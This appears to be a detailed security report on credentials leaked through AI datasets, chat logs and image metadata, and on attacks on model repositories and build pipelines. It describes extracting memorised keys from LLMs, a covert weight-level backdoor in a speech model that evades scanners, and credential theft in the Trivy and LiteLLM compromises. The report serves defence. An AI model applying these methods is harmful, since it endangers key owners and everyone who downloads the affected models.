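In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey traced 63 live Hugging Face tokens to people who had published their own token in a dataset. It was usually the token they used to upload to Hugging Face, left in a notebook, cache file or backup.

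One login can leave more copies of a secret on a machine than the user expects. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 computers infected by Shai-Hulud 2, malicious software that spread through npm packages and collected secrets. On average, each live secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files, build output and the caches of programming tools. Since 59% of the machines were running build jobs, this figure may not apply to a researcher's laptop. But a person who removes one file before uploading a folder could easily miss another copy.

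### Metadata in generated images

ComfyUI is a popular open-source program for generating images. Users connect boxes called nodes, each of which does one job, and the program saves the whole arrangement inside every PNG image it produces. Anyone who downloads the image can load the arrangement and reproduce the result.

Marshall showed in *API Keys Leaking in PNG Metadata of AI Images* that these images can also contain keys. Some ComfyUI nodes need a key to call a paid service, such as Google's Gemini models. ComfyUI's own nodes hide the key, but people who write add-on nodes have no special field for secrets. They have to ask for the key in an ordinary text box, and ComfyUI saves the contents of text boxes in the image.

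Bypassing a node that contains a key does not keep the key out of the image, because ComfyUI writes two blocks of text into the file. The first describes the nodes that ran, and the second describes everything on the screen, including the bypassed node and its key. The server version has a setting that turns this metadata off, but the desktop version does not show one.

Marshall collected 2.49 million images from ten communities on Discord, a chat service, and found ComfyUI metadata in 159,752 of them. Of these, 681 (about 0.4%) contained a live key. There were fewer distinct keys than images, since one Gemini key appeared in 49 images. A team that adds sample images made with ComfyUI to its model's page could publish a key without uploading any code. Saving a copy of each image without the metadata removes the key.

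### Do AI projects leak more than other software?

The hosted-application study found hard-coded tokens in 4,846 of 972,546 applications, or about 0.5%. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites GitGuardian's report of secrets in 4.61% of the 69.6 million public repositories it scanned for 2024. GitGuardian's figure for 2025 is 5.6%. The studies counted different things, so the roughly tenfold gap may not mean that AI applications leak secrets less often than ordinary software.

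| Source | What it examined | Share with a secret |
|---|---|---|
| *Your Space is My Zone* | Hosted AI applications | 0.5% |
| GitGuardian, cited by Kenney and colleagues | Public GitHub repositories, 2024 | 4.61% |
| GitGuardian | Public GitHub repositories, 2025 | 5.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | PyPI packages | 7.47% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Popular GitHub repositories | 24.78% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mini-programs in the Chinese app WeChat | 30.08% |
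| Wiz | Leading AI companies, with employees' accounts | 65% |

A secret can be in more places in a repository than in a hosted application. GitGuardian scans commits as developers publish them, so it counts a key even if somebody removes it an hour later. But the hosted-application team downloaded files with Hugging Face's command-line program, which normally fetches only the current version. A hosted application can also be a single short script, while the popular repositories that Zhou and colleagues scanned averaged about 720 files each.

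Measuring by file instead of by project can reverse the ranking of platforms. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, WeChat mini-programs had the highest share of projects with a secret. But in the sample of files that they checked by hand, mini-programs had fewer than two secrets per thousand files, compared with about five for PyPI packages and nearly thirteen for GitHub repositories.

The scanners also differ in what they count as a secret. Both KeySentinel and GitGuardian look for passwords that people made up as well as keys with a recognisable format, but GitGuardian filters out many apparent test credentials. For its more error-prone detectors, GitGuardian also counts a secret only if it was valid when it first appeared. Kenney and colleagues describe GitGuardian's figure as a vendor's measurement and not a census, because it depends on choices like these. In its 2026 report, GitGuardian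 used a better filter for false alarms and revised its 2024 count of new secrets on GitHub from 23.8 million to about 21 million. Part of the change from 4.61% to 5.6% could therefore come from the method.

One study, using the same scanner for both platforms, detected tokens in the source code of 2.2% of ModelScope applications and 0.3% of those on Hugging Face. Hugging Face scans uploads and warns their authors, which may account for some of the gap, although the study did not test this.

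None of these studies ran the same scanner on AI projects and on other projects of similar size and age, which a fair comparison would require. Wiz's 65% figure has no comparison group of companies outside AI, and Wiz started by assuming that any company with enough activity on GitHub has leaked secrets.

GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before, while leaked secrets of all kinds rose by 34%. Some of the growth in AI service leaks is probably due to the many detectors for these services that GitGuardian added during the year. The count also reflects the use of AI services in general, since an online shop that adds a chatbot can leak an OpenAI key, so it is weak evidence about teams that train models.

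The report also compared commits that developers wrote with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with other public commits. Over the year, 3.2% of the Claude Code commits leaked a secret, against 1.5% of all commits. The exact ratio is doubtful, because 3.2% is 32 per thousand, and the report gives a monthly peak of only 31 secrets per thousand Claude Code commits. A yearly average should not be higher than the monthly peak. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per thousand, about the same as for commits by people alone. For much of the year, the Claude Code commits were about twice as long as the others, which may explain much of the difference.

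## How public datasets copy leaked credentials

A researcher who notices a storage key in their personal GitHub repository can delete the repository within minutes. By then, a copy of the code may already be in a dataset for training language models, and other people may have built their own datasets from that one. The key in each copy works until someone revokes it.

### From one leak to many datasets

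When a key appears in public code, on a web page or in a chatbot conversation, a crawler (a program that downloads pages or repositories in bulk) may save a copy. Someone then adds the crawler's files to a corpus, a large collection of text for training models, and other teams publish filtered or combined versions of it as new datasets.

Truffle Security's *Millions of India KYC Records Exposed by a Leaked Database Key* traces how one database login spread from GitHub into public datasets. (Truffle Security makes the secret scanner TruffleHog, and KYC, "know your customer", is the identity check that banks and other firms carry out on new customers.) On 8 May 2019, someone uploaded a small web application to a GitHub repository named test_repo. The code contained the login for a database linked to inVOID, an Indian start-up that ran KYC checks. The repository had no description, stars or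 forks, but its code ended up in datasets based on The Stack, a corpus of public code. Truffle Security found the login in four datasets on Hugging Face, and it still worked.

More recently, credentials have also entered public datasets through chat logs. Researchers publish collections of conversations between people and chatbots, and someone who asks a chatbot why their script fails may paste in the script with a key still in it. Ayrey found a live AWS key from a Brazilian lending company in one such collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which other people had copied about 18 times.

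### The 2026 scan of Hugging Face

Ayrey's team at Truffle Security set out to scan every public dataset on Hugging Face. They downloaded all branches of about 815,000 dataset repositories, converted tables and archives to text, searched the text with TruffleHog, and tested the keys it found with the services that had issued them. The scan finished without errors for about 670,000 repositories. It covered 186.9 million files and 7.6 petabytes of data, and found 221,303 different live secrets in 6,003 datasets.

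Fewer than 1% of the datasets contained a live secret, but those included some of the best-known corpora. The main types Ayrey describes are as follows.

| Type of secret | Live secrets | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Keys for AI services | 11,496 | Include 1,429 for Google's Gemini and 742 for OpenAI |
| Database logins | 8,594 | Mostly for MongoDB, a popular database program |
| Google Cloud service account keys | 8,557 | Belong to 3,811 projects |
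| Slack tokens and Mailgun keys | 5,885 | All but 231 are for Mailgun, a service for sending email |
| AWS keys | 3,343 | 907 could list storage buckets |
| Hugging Face tokens | 787 | 237 had write access |
| GitHub tokens | 349 | 223 could change code |
| Docker Hub tokens | 318 | Could upload container images |

These types make up only about 18% of the total, so they represent the more dangerous secrets rather than typical ones.

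The scan did not cover Hugging Face's storage buckets. Ayrey said that Truffle Security had since searched them, had found a "vast quantity" of new keys and would publish the results separately. As of 5 December 2026, no post title on the company's blog, *The Dig*, announced those results.

### How widely a key spreads

Of the live secrets, 44% were in more than one dataset and 19,380 were in ten or more. Nearly all of those 19,380 (99.3%) had passed through a large corpus of scraped code or web pages. The Stack and its forks contained 51,571 different live secrets, and Dolma, a family of corpora from the Allen Institute for AI, contained 28,110. Two near-identical uploads of stack-edu, a selection of code from The Stack, contained the same 19,977 live secrets.

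One key appeared 10,162 times across 1,131 datasets. It belonged to a customer of Infura, a service that connects programs to blockchains. Someone had pasted it into a ChatGPT conversation that became part of WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. Other teams then reused WildChat in their own datasets.

This Infura key appears in nearly a fifth of the 6,003 affected datasets. If many of those datasets contain no other live secret, revoking the key would noticeably lower the total. The count of 221,303 better measures how many credentials leaked, because it includes the key only once.

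Revoking the Infura key makes every copy useless, as Ayrey says in a post about the leak. Earlier in the same post, Ayrey writes that revoking the key at the source "does nothing about the other 1,130 copies", which would be true of deleting it from WildChat.

### Strangers' keys and publishers' own keys

Most of the secrets that Ayrey could trace belonged to people with no connection to the dataset. About 700 of the traceable Hugging Face tokens had arrived with scraped material, compared with 63 that people had published in their own datasets. The traceable AWS, Google Cloud, Azure, Docker and database credentials all belonged to someone other than the publisher, but the post does not give their number.

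Publishers leak their own credentials less often, but these leaks can put the dataset at risk. An administrator of several organisations that publish training data left a write token in one of those organisations' datasets. A developer included a GitHub token in a speech dataset, and the token had permission to administer an organisation, publish packages and delete repositories.

When Hugging Face emails a publisher about a leaked credential, the publisher can revoke it if it is their own. If they copied it from a stranger, they can only remove it from the dataset or try to find its owner.

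### What the leaked keys open

Most of the database logins gave access to very little data. The median MongoDB installation held 2.8 megabytes, and names such as "myfirstdatabase" suggest tutorials and side projects. Only 89 MongoDB installations and five Postgres databases held more than a gigabyte. The largest held 617.7 gigabytes, more than a sixth of the 3.5 terabytes accessible through all the logins.

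A database's size is an imperfect guide to the harm its exposure could cause, since the email addresses and passwords of a few thousand users fit in a megabyte. Ayrey's team measured the databases without reading their contents, so they could not tell how many of the small ones held sensitive data.

The AWS keys gave access to at least 185 terabytes of stored data, but buckets can hold public images as well as customer records. The team checked the settings of buckets in the largest accounts and found 51.7 terabytes, or 28% of the total, in buckets whose owners had blocked public access. The remaining 72% may include both public files and private data that the team did not check.

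A few leaked keys give access to far more than one database or bucket. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* describes an August 2026 retest of 10,616 AWS keys leaked through Hugging Face datasets, code, container images and other routes. Of these keys, 88% still worked, and 768 of the working keys, or about 8%, gave full control of a company's AWS account.

The inVOID login was one of the most serious finds in the Hugging Face scan. Ayrey estimated that it gave access to personal data on roughly 3.7% of the world's population, but the follow-up he promised gives only weak support for that figure. Bureau, which announced in 2023 that it had bought inVOID, had said its platform had verified more than 300 million identities, and Truffle Security converted that number into a share of the world's population. Truffle Security did not confirm that the database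 held all 300 million, and some of Bureau's checks may have had nothing to do with inVOID.

The largest collection that Truffle Security saw in the database had 16.1 million documents. If each described a different person, which the company does not claim, the collection would cover about 0.2% of the world's population. Other collections may have covered more people. In individual records, the company found full identity document numbers, some combined with facial data. Exposure on even this scale would be serious, though Truffle Security did not establish that anyone had stolen the data.

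### The estimate of $920,000 a year

Ayrey also estimated how much AI use thieves could charge to the owners of leaked keys. The scan found 742 live OpenAI keys and 26 live Anthropic keys, 768 in all (the match with the number of AWS keys above is a coincidence). At both companies, the lowest paid tier has a default spending limit of $100 a month, so the calculation is

768 keys × $100 × 12 months = $921,600 a year

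A spending limit is the most that an account can be charged, so adding up limits does not give a minimum for theft. On this evidence alone, the guaranteed minimum is zero. Ayrey calls the total a floor because some accounts have higher limits, but Ayrey did not know the balances, and a service may accept a key even if its account has no credit. Two keys from the same account would also share one $100 limit. The owner may use part of that limit, and is likely to notice if a thief uses all of it every month for a year.

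The true figure could also be much higher. The estimate leaves out more than 10,000 keys for other AI services. OpenAI's top tier has a limit of $50,000 a month, so a thief with one key at that tier could spend $600,000 in a year, about two-thirds of the estimate. Ayrey found 160 OpenAI keys belonging to organisations, and these are more likely than personal keys to have high limits. The $920,000 is what thieves could spend if each of the 768 keys belonged to a separate, funded account on the lowest tier and nobody intervened.

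### Scans of the web and of public code

*Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) had already reported a smaller scan by the same company. It covered the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. That edition held 400 terabytes of compressed data from 2.67 billion pages. TruffleHog found 11,908 live secrets on 2.76 million pages, about one page in a thousand.

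63% of the secrets were on more than one page, so much of the copying had happened before anyone built a dataset. A key for Walk Score, which rates how walkable an address is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Leon notes that some web developers use the same key for several clients' sites, which may explain the repetition.

Despite its title, the post describes a scan of the public archive, not of DeepSeek's own files. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, may have filtered out many of these pages before training.

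The 2026 scan of Hugging Face covered 19 times as much data as the Common Crawl scan and found nearly 19 times as many live secrets, so the higher total is not evidence that leaks had become more common. The two sets of data are also too different for the similar rates to mean much.

Newer corpora could add many more keys. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) examined The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public repositories completed in August 2025. It found 543,699 secrets that still worked in July 2026, more than ten times as many as Ayrey found in The Stack and its forks. They appeared in 1,103,438 places. The snapshot contains only the current version of each repository's main branch, so the count excludes keys that remain only in the git history.

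Truffle Security also reports that leaks have become more common per file. It found 3.72 live secrets per million files last changed in 2014, and 11.62 per million in files from 2025. However, the owners of the older keys had eleven more years to revoke them, so some of the rise would appear even if developers had leaked keys at a constant rate.

### Secrets that models memorise

Anyone who downloads a dataset can search it for keys and get exact copies. A trained model does not store its training data in a searchable form, but it can memorise some strings and reproduce them. It can also generate fake keys, so someone who gets a key from a model does not know whether it is real.

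In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how often someone who sees only a model's answers can recover the keys it has memorised. They fine-tuned three open models, which means training them further, on a small set of examples containing 100 keys for each of five services. They recovered an average of 35 to 49 of the 100 keys per service, depending on the model. Results for individual services ranged from 5 keys to 65. Most of the plausible-looking keys the models produced were false, and only about one in forty of the OpenAI keys was real.

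These models were trained on only a small set of examples, all containing keys. A model trained on billions of files would probably memorise a much smaller share of the keys in them. The researchers also tested three deployed models, including one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three returned keys that matched code on GitHub. The paper shows six of these keys but gives no overall rate, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not test whether the keys worked. Since the keys were already public, a thief could have found them more easily by searching GitHub.

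Copying between datasets may make models more likely to memorise credentials. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that models reproduce repeated text disproportionately often. A team that combines several datasets without removing duplicates could train its model on the same key many times.

Memorisation matters more when the training data is private, because the model may then be the only way an outsider can get the secret. *Leaking LoRa* (2025), a study of passwords in fine-tuned models, points out that employees save passwords in documents and customers type them into support chats, and that companies may fine-tune models on both. Deleting a password from the files does not remove it from a model that has already memorised it, but changing the password makes the memorised copy useless.

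## What write access to a model repository allows

Lasso and Truffle Security found hundreds of leaked Hugging Face tokens with write access. Like most leaked credentials, a write token endangers its owner and the people whose data the owner keeps, but it also endangers anyone who downloads the owner's models.

A stranger who found the hub write token in the speech lab's shared configuration file could use it to cause three kinds of harm.

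| Harm | Permission needed | What the lab might notice | What a downloader might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying private models or data | Read | Probably nothing, since no file changes | Nothing |
| Deleting or replacing files | Write access to that repository | A new commit in the history | A failed download after a deletion, often nothing after a replacement |
| Publishing a new model under the lab's name | Permission to create repositories in the lab's account | An unfamiliar model on its page | Nothing, since the account is genuine |

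The lab can restore a replaced file from git's history once it notices the change, but the commit may look routine. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that git controls who can upload but does not check who wrote a commit, so an intruder could enter a lab member's name as the author. Cloud storage may keep no history. Anyone with the storage link that Microsoft exposed from 2020 to 2023 could have overwritten a model without creating a commit on GitHub, and the download instructions would have looked the same.

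Attackers imitate trusted names. In May 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer (2026) found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word. The repository included a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers had probably inflated the figure. A careful visitor could have noticed that the account did not belong to OpenAI, but that clue would have been missing if the attackers had held a write token for OpenAI's real account.

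### Why loading some models runs code

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. PyTorch, a popular library for training models, saves them by default in pickle, Python's own format for storing objects.

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding stored objects, and Python carries them out when a program loads the file. Some of these instructions import a function from a Python library and call it. Ordinary weight files need such calls to turn raw numbers back into PyTorch objects, but whoever writes the file chooses which function to call. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the choices include Python's built-in functions for running any code supplied as text. A malicious file can therefore run code as soon as someone loads the model. That code has the same permissions as the program that loaded it, so it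 can also search the machine for more credentials.

PyTorch reduced this danger in version 2.6, released in 2025, by limiting its loading function to an approved list of functions by default. Older versions, and scripts that turn the restriction off, still execute every instruction in the file.

Pickle remains common. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on a pickle scanner, examined 10,023 popular, recently created repositories on Hugging Face and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). *PickleBall* (2025) points out that people who convert a model to a safer format often keep the pickle version for older programs. Repositories with both versions had 1.70 billion downloads a month, but this figure does not measure how many people loaded the pickle file.

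### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face developed safetensors, a format that stores weights without executable code. A file begins with a list of each array's name, size and position, followed by the numbers. The format has no way to import or call a function, so loading the file only copies numbers into memory. The security company Trail of Bits audited it, and EleutherAI announced the result in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Some programs load a pickle file if they cannot find a safetensors one, so users who want this protection need to set their programs to require safetensors.

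The safetensors format does not prevent someone from replacing the weights. The stranger could train the lab's recogniser a little further so that it drops the word "not" after a particular politician's name, then save the result in the same format with the same array names and sizes. Every program would load the file normally, and a malware scanner would find nothing because the file contains no code. The model's average error rate would hardly change, because the name is rare in the test recordings. Someone would discover the change only by comparing the file with the original or by happening to test a sentence in which "not" follows that name.

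Other files in a repository also affect what happens on the user's machine. Some models come with Python code, which Hugging Face's Transformers library is meant to run only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (June 2026) reported that a malicious configuration file could run code even when this setting was off. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, described three similar flaws in Diffusers, the company's library for image generators. Avoiding pickle would not by itself have protected a user from these attacks.

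### One replaced file and three users

Suppose the lab signs its recogniser digitally and publishes it on a Monday. On Friday, the stranger uses the leaked hub token to replace the weights. Over the weekend, a radio station, a university archive and a hospital download the model.

The radio station's script requests the model by name, so the hub sends the newest version. The station receives the altered weights without any warning. Even if it had downloaded the model earlier, it might still have received them, because the hub's download program normally checks for a newer version.

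The archive's script pins a revision, meaning that it specifies a particular commit, in this case Monday's. A commit's identifier is a hash, a short string computed from the files and their history. For a large file, git stores a small pointer containing the file's own hash, so changing one number in the weights changes both hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The stranger's file therefore belongs to a new commit, and the archive still gets the original. The script has to give the commit's identifier rather than a branch or tag name, because someone with write access can move a branch or tag to a different commit.

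Pinning only preserves the version that the user chose. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes two models that an attacker uploaded in November 2026 with malware attached to the end of the file. At first, nothing in the models led anyone to run it. On 26 November the attacker changed the models' chat templates, the short scripts that prepare each prompt, so that every reply began with a command. Pasting that command into a terminal would start the malware. A user who had pinned an earlier commit would have avoided the command but would still have had the malware on disk.

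Until the archive changes the pinned commit, it will also miss any corrections the lab makes. If the stranger deletes the whole repository, the archive's download will fail unless the archive has kept a copy.

The hospital checks the file's signature rather than comparing its hash with one the lab has published. If the published hash was on the model's own page, the stranger could have replaced it along with the file.

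To sign the model, the lab's software lists every file with its hash, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* calls a manifest, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key or certificate can check the signature. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the manifest covers the configuration and other supporting files as well as the weights, so checking the signature can also reveal a changed configuration file.

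The new weights fail the hospital's check because they do not match the hash in the manifest. The stranger could write a new manifest but could not sign it without the lab's private key. They could also delete the signature, so the hospital's software has to reject unsigned models as well as those with a bad signature.

### When someone steals the signing key

A valid signature shows only that someone with the signing key signed exactly these files. The model could still be unsafe, and someone other than the key's owner may have used the key. If the lab had saved its signing key in the same configuration file as the hub token, the stranger could sign the altered model, and it would pass the hospital's check. The archive would then be the only one of the three with the original weights.

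The Strategy Unit's *Verifying Git Commits* (2025) warns that anyone who obtains a developer's signing key can create signed commits in that developer's name. During a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, an intruder stole a key that the company's systems used to sign identity tokens, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The intruder could then create tokens that passed the systems' checks. That key did not sign models, but a stolen model-signing key would similarly let an intruder create model signatures that pass verification.

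Once a lab discovers that its model-signing key was stolen, it has to tell users to stop trusting the key. This also casts doubt on models the lab signed before the theft, since the thief could backdate a signature. An independent record of when each signature was made would let users keep trusting those made before the theft.

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, lets a lab sign models without storing a key. The signer logs in through an identity provider, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and signs the model. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where the lab could look for signatures it did not make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the user checks the model against the signer's claimed identity and identity provider. But someone who takes over the signer's login, or the build job that signs releases, can still produce a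 valid signature.

Hugging Face lets developers sign individual commits, which the hub then marks "Verified". Unsigned commits have no badge. If an attacker with write access replaced a file in a repository whose earlier commits were signed, a visitor would have to notice that the badge was missing. An attacker who had taken over the developer's whole account could presumably add their own key and get the badge.

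### How widely publishers sign models

The main standard for signing whole models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the release of OpenSSF's signing tool, which works with models of any format and size, in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the standard behind the tool.

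NVIDIA says it has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. It does not say how many models that is or how many customers check the signatures. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, says leading technology companies are already adopting model signing, but this gives little idea of how common the practice is.

Google (2025) planned to build signing into model hubs' upload process, which would spare publishers a separate step. The security menu in Hugging Face's documentation lists signed commits but has no entry for OpenSSF signing, so most people who download a model from the hub probably have no OpenSSF signature to check.

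### Malware scanning on Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository at every commit. It uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and a scan that lists the functions a pickle file would import, without loading the file. It also shows results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. A file without a badge is not necessarily clean, because its scan may be pending or may have failed, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*.

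Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These are not counts of malware, because legitimate models can also contain code, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes. Scanning therefore has to distinguish harmful code from legitimate code by its purpose.

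*DITTO* shows how often the pickle scan leaves this judgement to the user. Of 8,859 files with a valid result, Hugging Face labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A user who avoided every file marked "caution" would give up about a third of the files. Users who see this label often will probably learn to ignore it.

Scanners also miss malicious code outside the weights. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes 31 malicious repositories that the security company Pluto Security found in seven accounts. The attackers presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from China. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October 2026, although not every download necessarily infected a machine. It contained only a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software on the user's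 machine. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect what the Python code would do.

### Has anyone used a leaked token to alter a model?

Lasso and Truffle Security showed that the tokens they found had write access, but not that anyone had used them to alter a model. Wiz also did not report that anyone had altered the models in Microsoft's storage account.

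After its July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The intruder had obtained write access to source code, but according to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits. The company also checked its published packages and container images against the expected hashes, and they matched. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings apply only to what the investigators examined. No outside investigator had publicly confirmed the findings when noze wrote its account.

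Attackers used their own accounts to publish the malicious models that researchers reported in 2026, including the imitation of OpenAI's model, the fake Qwen2 models and the two models with attached malware. They did the same with a group of 13 repositories described in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). None of these reports describes an attacker using a leaked token to alter someone else's model.

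Attackers may find it easier to open a new account than to steal access to an existing one. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts behind the false Qwen2 models, 19 more repositories appeared within days. But tampering could also have gone unnoticed. The researchers who found the models with attached malware scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories for malicious templates and hidden programs. Their method could not have detected a safetensors file with slightly different weights.

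The lab that owns a leaked write token is in a better position to check whether its files were changed. If it recorded the hash of each file when training finished, it can compare those hashes with the hashes of the files now on the hub. Without such a record, it has to review every commit since the token leaked, and it may not know when that was.

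## How credentials held by build jobs and processing servers spread a break-in

The lab's build and training jobs would need working credentials while they ran, even if the lab kept every key out of its published files. Those jobs also run a lot of code written outside the lab. In March 2026, attackers hid malware in a security scanner that other projects ran in their build jobs, then used the credentials the malware collected to alter those projects too. In July, intruders used a malicious dataset on one of Hugging Face's processing servers to get into several of the company's internal systems.

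### How a running job gets its credentials

The simplest way to give a job a credential is through an environment variable, which the build service sets when the job starts. A job can also read a credential from a file that an earlier login left on the disk or that the service attaches to the container.

On a cloud provider's own machines, a program can instead request a temporary credential from the machine's identity service, which is reachable at a fixed internal address. The credential has the permissions the owner assigned to the machine. Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster, similarly gives containers a service account and usually places that account's token in a file inside each one.

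Any code that runs in a build job can usually use the job's credentials. Suppose the lab's build job installs 140 packages, tests the recogniser, scans it for vulnerabilities and uploads it. Only the upload needs the hub token, but a malicious package can read the token during the tests.

Aqua Security's *Update* (2026) lists what the malicious software in the March attack searched for, which included all four kinds of credential.

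| Where the job gets the credential | What the software tried to collect |
|---|---|
| Environment variables | Variables of the programs running the build, including cloud keys |
| Files | Saved logins for AWS, Google Cloud, Azure, git and Docker, and the .netrc file, which can hold a Weights & Biases key |
| Machine identity service | Temporary AWS credentials |
| Cluster service account | The account's token and the secrets stored in the cluster |

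GitHub's encrypted secret store offered little protection because, on GitHub's own machines, the software read secrets from the memory of the program running the job.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a copy, but malicious code can use them immediately and request new ones while the job runs. It can also use one credential to obtain others. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* describes how the same attackers' code used any AWS credentials it found to request the contents of AWS's secret store.

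### Aqua Security's incomplete rotation

The scanner was Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks container images, files and settings for known vulnerabilities. Thousands of software projects run it in their build jobs. Trend Micro points out that a scanner needs broad read access to do its work, so an altered one is well placed to collect credentials.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build jobs and stole a token belonging to aqua-bot, an account the project used for automation. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and began rotating its credentials, replacing each one and revoking the old one. Aqua later said that the rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and that the attackers had kept access through credentials that still worked.

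The attackers may also have stolen some of the replacement credentials. According to the vulnerability record reproduced by the security company Mondoo, the rotation took a few days, and the team did not revoke all the old ones at the same time.

Suppose a team has two tokens, A and B, and a thief has copied both. On Monday the team revokes A and saves its replacement in the settings of a build job. On Tuesday the thief uses B, which still works, to start a build job that reveals the new A. The team revokes and replaces B on Wednesday, but the thief still has a working copy of the new A. Revoking both old tokens before saving either replacement would have prevented this, but it would also have interrupted the builds.

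### The altered Trivy releases

Many projects run Trivy through a GitHub action, a ready-made step that a build job downloads from another repository. They usually specify the version by tag, and someone with enough access can move a tag to different code. At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers moved nearly all the tags of Trivy's main action, trivy-action, and all seven tags of another, setup-trivy. They also used the aqua-bot account to publish an altered version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4.

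A project that had used trivy-action safely for a year could run the attackers' code in its next build without changing any of its own files. The code collected credentials and then ran the real scan, so the output looked normal. The attackers had copied the authors, dates and messages of the original commits but could not copy GitHub's signatures, which build jobs do not normally check.

Accounts differ on how many trivy-action tags the attackers moved. Aqua's timeline, its list of affected components and the vulnerability record all give 76 of 77. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* gives 75 of 76, and one passage in Aqua's update also gives 75. Aqua marks that passage as a later addition, and some of the additions to its update came from other companies, so 76 of 77 is probably correct. In all the accounts, one tag was unaffected, which Aqua identifies as 0.35.0.

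Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC that day, but it also lists altered versions of trivy-action as dangerous until 05:40 the next morning, almost twelve hours after the attack began. On 22 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish two more altered versions of Trivy as container images. They also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that people who had downloaded Trivy's "latest" image between 19 and 23 March might have had credentials stolen. Those users could get an altered version without choosing a specific one.

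### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call language models from many companies through a single interface. A machine that runs it often holds keys for several of those companies, which makes it a valuable target.

LiteLLM's build used Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, identified three weaknesses in the build: all its steps shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases, and the build did not pin Trivy to a particular version. They believe that an altered copy of Trivy read the credentials during a scan.

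Boost Security counted more than 230 secrets in the environment variables of the job that ran the scan. The true number of credentials is lower, because the list includes ordinary settings such as a port number and the names of AWS regions. But it also includes a Hugging Face token, database addresses, keys for more than twenty AI services, and credentials for publishing on PyPI, even though the scan did not need permission to publish anything.

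It is less clear how the altered copy reached LiteLLM. In every log that Boost sampled from 19 to 24 March, the job installed a clean version, 0.69.3. LiteLLM did not use trivy-action either. Boost suggests that a developer or another job may have downloaded the altered program directly. If the publishing token came from a developer's computer, separating the build steps would not have protected it.

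The evidence that the two attacks were connected is stronger. The software hidden in Trivy contained the name of a criminal group, TeamPCP, and the attackers left the same name in LiteLLM's repositories. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the exposure of the publishing token to Trivy.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's usual release process. Its malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded version 1.82.8, which ran the code whenever any Python program started on the machine. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and keys for logging in to remote machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers.

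The attackers also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account and used it to close the public warning about version 1.82.8. They then made 70 private repositories public in just over three minutes. Boost's list of the riskiest of these repositories includes customers' LiteLLM deployments and a repository of stored credentials.

A mistake in the malicious code made it start so many processes that machines ran out of memory, and a researcher investigating the problem found the code. Trend Micro thinks it could otherwise have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

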